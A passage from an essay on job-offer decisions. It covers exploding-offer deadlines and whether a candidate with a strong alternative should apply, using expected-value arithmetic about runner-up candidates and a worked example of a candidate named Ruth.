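Deciding is harder when one offer has arrived and the other hasn't. Employers sometimes make exploding offers, which have very short deadlines; Grilo had a day to respond. Newswise's *The Mathematics Behind Exploding Offers* describes a model by Zorc and Tsetlin in which an employer can expect to do better by setting a longer deadline if the job seeker's chances of other offers, or the value of those offers, will change over time. The model leaves out social and behavioural factors, but a candidate who asks for an extra week can fairly point out that it may suit the employer too. A longer deadline also keeps the runner-up waiting, so the candidate should ask only for as long as the other employer needs, and tell that employer about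 the deadline.

### Applying when you expect to refuse

Some people might conclude they would turn down any offer because someone else could do the job. If nothing the employer told them would change their minds, they shouldn't apply, since they would only waste other people's time and delay the hire.

Few people's reasons are that firm, though. A candidate can test hers by asking whether any answer from the employer would make her accept. Suppose she has other work worth 70, and the other values are the same as in the starting case. If the employer would otherwise hire the runner-up, her taking the job loses 20 (100 + 40 − 90 − 70). If it would otherwise hire nobody, her taking the job gains 30. With a 0.8 chance of the first case, the average is −10, which looks like a reason not to apply.

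But she doesn't have to decide in advance. She can apply and, if she gets an offer, ask whether the post would otherwise stay empty and accept only if it would. That is worth 0.2 × 30, or 6 per offer, compared with nothing if she never applies. She would refuse the other four offers out of five, so applying is worthwhile only if the loss from each refusal is less than 7.5, or 270 hours. On the earlier figures, a quick refusal, with a 1 in 20 chance of losing the runner-up, loses about 76 hours. A slow one, with a 1 in 4 chance, loses 380 and would wipe out the benefit. Someone with a strong alternative can therefore reasonably apply, as long as she asks early and answers fast.

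It is also odd to refuse because the employer must have ranked the candidates wrongly. If its judgement of Ruth is too poor to trust, so is its judgement of the runner-up, and she has no reason to think the runner-up is better than she is.

The answers would hardly matter for Ruth, who has no useful safety work to go back to. Taking the job adds 50 if the non-profit would otherwise hire the runner-up, and 100 if it would otherwise hire nobody. She should decline only if the runner-up would do harm worth more than 10 on the same scale without the job, and the non-profit is unlikely to know that or to tell her.
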